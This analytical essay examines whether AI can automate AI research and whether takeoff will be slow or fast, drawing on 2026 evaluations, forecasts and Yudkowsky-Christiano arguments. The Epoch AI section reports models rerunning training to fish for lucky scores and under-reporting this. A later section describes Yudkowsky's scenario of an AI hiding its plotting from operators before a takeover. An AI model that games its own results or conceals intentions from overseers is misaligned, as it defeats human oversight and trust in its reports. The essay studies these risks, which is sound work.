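*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent something. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new way of training a language model after pretraining. Human researchers had recently published such a method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access, and was asked to beat a strong existing method. It had to think of an idea, program it, test it and decide when to stop.

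On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying methods the model already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a similar weakness in Fable 5.1, a poor sense of which results are due to chance, but it was much more damaging here, where the model had to judge its own success.

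The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data. Astra did best by partly rebuilding it without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

This is the best experimental evidence for the defence, but it covers only one invention. The comparison also favours the humans, because a published method is one success from many attempts by many research groups. Most human researchers who spent 3,000 hours of computing on the same problem would not have matched it either. To compare models with individual people, Epoch AI would have to give the same task to human teams and count how many succeed.

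Models are weakest at deciding what to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Such choices are hard to score because experienced researchers don't always agree. When Anthropic had AI safety researchers compare 92 pairs of research proposals, it estimated that another researcher would make the same choice about 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by models with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. This method measures how well models predict what researchers will do, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

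### What would refute the defence

Byrnes's defence includes testable predictions. He wrote that language models would never be able to found and run a large company unaided, whatever training and supporting software developers added. He also expected them to remain useful research tools, like search engines or programming software, and never become autonomous researchers comparable to humans. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes his belief that developers can't turn the later stages of a language model's training into real continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as people do. Byrnes also claimed that language models would not reach superintelligence, and said "we'll find out one way or the other quite soon".

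Byrnes's prediction about companies has held so far. His prediction about research is now much more doubtful, since thousands of agents working together have solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, and a model has chosen experiments more efficiently than experts. Byrnes can reply that people picked the mathematical problem and wrote the eight research problems, and that models did badly when Epoch AI asked for an invention. To explain how a simple idea might stay hidden despite huge rewards, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved even with a million-dollar prize on offer. The comparison still makes his point, but AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis, which makes it harder to believe that language models will play only a minor part in finding the core.

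Only some of Benson-Tilsen's evidence still holds. Models can now learn small, unfamiliar games from less experience than most people need, and they have proved theorems that experts could not, but they still need far more data than a person to learn a profession. He also roughly forecast that, even if AI companies automated most of their research, human judgement would keep progress from going much faster than about twice its pace at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no sign of a bottleneck. The estimate is already near Benson-Tilsen's limit although people still supervise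 the work, so a figure of three or four times within a year or two would count against his forecast.

Other predictions are too loose to test. *A Bear Case*, a 2025 essay, predicted that no known way of improving models would be enough to reach AGI. That was wrong within about a year by the definition that Chen and his co-authors use, but it may still be right by Byrnes's. In June 2026 Byrnes wrote that he regretted using the word "plateau" in an earlier essay about language models, and compared them to chess programs, which keep getting better but will not take over the world. On that view, models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter a great deal. This can be tested only if people who hold the view name those other things in advance, as Byrnes did with founding a company, and don't change them later.

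They would also have to say what counts as a language model. Suppose a company adds a way for its model to keep learning after release, and the model then picks up an unfamiliar job over several months as a person would. Byrnes could call this a new kind of AI and say that he was right. A fair rule would be to count any system that developers first pretrained to predict human text. Under that rule, any of these results would count strongly against the defence:

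- a model invents training methods as good as several unseen human ones, and reports honestly how well they work;
- a model learns an ordinary job from about as much experience as a new employee gets, without its developers collecting data for that job;
- a group of models builds a large company with no human help.

Byrnes's forecast of a quick crossing has to be tested separately, once somebody builds the new kind of AI. He guessed in 2025 that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away. If a system that learns without imitating human text begins to do useful intellectual work and is still no better than the best people three years later, his forecast will have failed. If it passes them within months, Yudkowsky's drawing will have been accurate for the kind of AI he had in mind, though not for the language models that came first.

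## What does a slow crossing mean for the sudden-takeover argument?

Yudkowsky and others warned that an AI might become able to overpower humanity before anyone could respond, and the narrow-range claim suggested how little time people would have. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Scott Alexander illustrated this with a machine that gains two points of intelligence a year. On his first made-up scale, the machine would take fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein, giving people time to work with such machines as equals, test them and build institutions for cooperation. He then called this scale ridiculous from an evolutionary point of view and replaced it with one on which the chimpanzee scores 60, the village idiot 90, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. On that scale, the same machine would go from the village idiot to Einstein in five years, and from the average human to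 Einstein in one.

A crossing this short, or shorter, would leave safety researchers with hardly any systems to learn from that were useful but still manageable. The public would get little warning. The first project to reach human level might also get far ahead before anyone else had a comparable AI.

### What the years since GPT-3 have refuted

All three conclusions depend on reading the claim as one about time, and so far they have been wrong about the human range. Researchers have had more than six years to study models that do some human work well, and the public has been using them for most of that time. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that freely available models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. Alexander once wrote that if AI "saunters lazily" through the human level, the world would probably end up with many roughly equal AIs, and the main worry would be who controls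 them. The first part of that prediction describes 2026 fairly well.

As Buck Shlegeris complained, many early predictions from Yudkowsky's circle made sense only if the crossing was very short. The clearest example is the plan of Yudkowsky's institute. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in the 2008 debate, the institute's website was asking for money in 2006 to build a self-improving AI. A small charity could hope to get there first only if the decisive step came before AI was valuable enough to attract huge investment. If AI becomes useful years before that step, large companies have time to far outspend any charity.

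A slow crossing doesn't guarantee a useful warning. Yudkowsky described how an AI might come to hide its intentions in September 2021, in comments on a document by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. At first the AI plots openly because it hasn't realised that its operators are watching. Once it does, the visible plotting stops, and the operators congratulate themselves on having fixed the problem. He also argued that month that an AI able to conceal 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one sure of concealing everything would act. If he is right, a small gain in ability could cause a sudden change in behaviour, even if ability had been rising slowly for a decade.

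Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI would want to take over before it realised it should hide this. If so, a slow crossing helps, because it gives people longer to catch an AI that is still plotting openly. He doubted that they would use the chance well, noting that Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans by then and their institutions had changed very little in response.

### Arguments that never needed a narrow range

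In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky used the closeness of the village idiot and Einstein in intelligence to argue that people underestimate its power. He wrote that people who hear the word "intelligence" tend to think of a clever professor and conclude that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". He wanted them to think instead of what separates humans from mice, which includes persuasion, long-term planning and the invention of weapons. If he was right, an AI far more intelligent than us would be dangerous however long it took to reach that level.

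Yudkowsky's case for speed rested on self-improvement, the subject of several of his chapters in the published debate with Hanson. His later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much smarter an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Those returns don't depend on the distance in intelligence between two humans.

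In a simple example from the FAQ, an AI at first makes a breakthrough in AI research every nine days, and each one speeds it up by about 10%. Within three months, it is making one every second.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the mathematics behind such stories. Economists often write the rate of improvement as

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI's capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly current capability feeds into further progress. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 0.71 years, the third takes half a year, and the formula reaches infinity after about 3.4 years.

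The formula leaves out the time it takes an AI to design, train and test its successor. Forethought calls this the generation time, and shows that growth can't approach a vertical line unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the FAQ's example it does, with rounds of improvement shrinking from nine days to one second. If a round could never take less than a week, gains of 10% a round would still multiply the AI's ability about 142 times in a year (1.1⁵²), which is extremely fast but not an explosion in three months. If a round took three months, the yearly gain would be only 46%.

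Self-improvement could also make the conclusions that the slow crossing refuted become true. Forethought warns that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate ones, and that a lead of a few months could become decisive. These dangers would begin whenever the feedback from self-improvement became strong, even if AI had already spent ten years in the human range.

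In his 2021 comments to Tallinn, Yudkowsky strongly predicted that an AI "well above the von Neumann level" would improve itself to superintelligence. John von Neumann was a mathematician and one of the quickest thinkers of the twentieth century. Yudkowsky was less sure about lower levels. He thought von Neumann could very likely do it if he could read his own source code and test changes on copies of himself, and that something in some sense dumber than a human might manage it too.

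So the part of the forecast he was surest of starts at about the point where the human range ends on his drawing. No AI had reached that level across the board by December 2026, so the years since GPT-3 haven't tested that part. This is a fair defence of the 2021 prediction, but not of the older one about the human range.

### Two reasons to expect self-improvement to be slower

Yudkowsky had expected AI to depend mainly on clever algorithms. In the debate he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. An AI that needs only better algorithms can improve itself quietly on the computers it already has, but one that needs more chips has to buy, steal or build them, which takes time and is easier to notice.

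*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson did better on this question. According to one figure from the discussion of the review, image-recognition algorithms became about 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Other estimates, more favourable to Yudkowsky, put the yearly gain from better computer vision algorithms at 1.3 to 10 times, compared with about 4 times from more computing. Algorithms are clearly important, but nobody has matched today's models on anything like a 2008 desktop.

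Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the obstacle is a lack of practice. Models are best at programming partly because the internet is full of finished programs, while for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary without any games, and points out that there is no public archive of how people negotiate with militias or close an investment deal. Even a large team of automated AI researchers would have no way to tell whether its newest model had become better at such things. In programming too, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test.

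If Reed is right, AI could automate AI research completely and still need years of ordinary use to become superhuman at most jobs. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against him, because models learned unfamiliar games without prior practice. He anticipates this type of objection and answers that researchers can't perfect a general learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But his argument is less reassuring about a takeover, which might require only a few abilities. Hacking, for example, is mostly programming, and a computer can often check whether an attack has worked.

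### Could gains become rapid near genius level?

A later argument gives a reason to expect a sudden jump even without self-improvement. In 1905, while working full time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete packets, explained the jittering motion of tiny particles in a liquid, and published special relativity. His brain was about the same size as other physicists' and had the same basic design. Proponents infer that, near the top of the human range, a small change in a mind can produce an enormous change in what it achieves. Developers who adjust a model that is almost at Einstein's level might then be surprised by how much more it can do.

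The weak step is the inference from achievement to ability. Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, so a physicist who is consistently one year ahead of everyone else could get credit for every major discovery in the field. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, when Einstein published his theory. But credit for being first doesn't explain all of Einstein's lead. Most physicists resisted his idea that light comes in packets until the early 1920s, so on that question he was well over a decade ahead.

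Einstein's case may also not carry over to machines. Our ancestors gained little from being good at abstract physics, so evolution may have left easy improvements unmade, and Einstein may have had a few by luck. AI companies already train their models hard on abstract reasoning and have probably found many of the easy improvements.

Mathematics is the best place to look for such a jump, because AI has passed the best people there. OpenAI's models went from struggling with a school exam to an Olympiad gold medal in fourteen months, and from there to the Navier–Stokes proof in another fourteen. The second step looks much bigger to a mathematician, though there is no unit for comparing the two. It also took about 10,000 agents, rather than a small adjustment to one mind. In AI research, the TasteVal tests found no acceleration in the quality of models' final results. The evidence is consistent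 with progress speeding up somewhat near the top of the human range, at least in mathematics, but not with anything like a jump within weeks.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano proposed a test that could settle the argument about takeoff without measuring intelligence. By his definition, which AI Impacts lists alongside Bostrom's, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output has been growing by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years, so neither event has happened and the test is unresolved.

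Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a slightly worse version of a technology often has almost no effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes, he wrote, were not working planes that flew 80% slower, and chimpanzees haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argued that regulation would hold back weaker AI, since a vaccine designed in an hour wouldn't be approved any sooner than one people can already design in a day. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. Ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with both men's views. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

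The definition can also give a surprising verdict. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until late. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes up a thousandth of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%:

| Year | AI | Everything else | Total | Growth in the year |
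|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 0.4 | 103.0 | 103.4 | 3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 106.1 | 107.7 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 109.3 | 115.7 | 7% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 112.6 | 138.2 | 19% |
| 5 | 102.4 | 115.9 | 218.3 | 58% |
| 6 | 409.6 | 119.4 | 529.0 | 142% |

The first one-year doubling of total output begins a little over four and a half years in. Output rises by only 67% in the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI part of the economy grows at the same rate throughout. If AI tripled each year instead of quadrupling, output would slightly more than double in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow.

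A slow crossing of the human range can therefore lead to a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's definition. Some forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years think this is likely, because weaker systems won't have time to spread through the economy and double its output. Others think output is the wrong thing to watch, since people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up.

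### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The companies gave conflicting evidence on this in 2026. In September, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Its October securities filing reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, so writing the code is a much smaller achievement than leading the research.

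Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

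Some of the disagreement disappears once the share of work is converted into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). If Google's AI needed no human time for 12% of code changes and saved none on the others, programming would go 1.14 times as fast, which would be hard to detect in an index of overall progress. Both figures are probably too low, because AI also helps people work faster on the tasks they still lead. But faster programming doesn't help much if researchers are waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

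METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. That is higher than this arithmetic suggests, though the low end of METR's range is 1.3 times. The estimates also concern different companies, and DeepMind may have been behind Anthropic in handing research over to AI.

Even a twofold speed-up fits badly with Yudkowsky's old expectation that a self-improving AI would "either flatline or blow up". At Anthropic, AI's contribution to research has grown over months, under supervision, while outsiders tried to measure it. But the kind of explosion Forethought's formula describes would also begin with a modest speed-up, so we can't tell from this stage whether one is coming.

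The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the feedback is about to become much stronger. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. In the update, the forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so DeepMind's contrary report is a reason for caution.

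If the forecast is right, AI will have taken about seven years to get from GPT-3's level to that of the best human researchers, and may need only months more to pass experts at nearly everything else. People would then have years of experience with models weaker than themselves, but very little with models better than they are at AI research.
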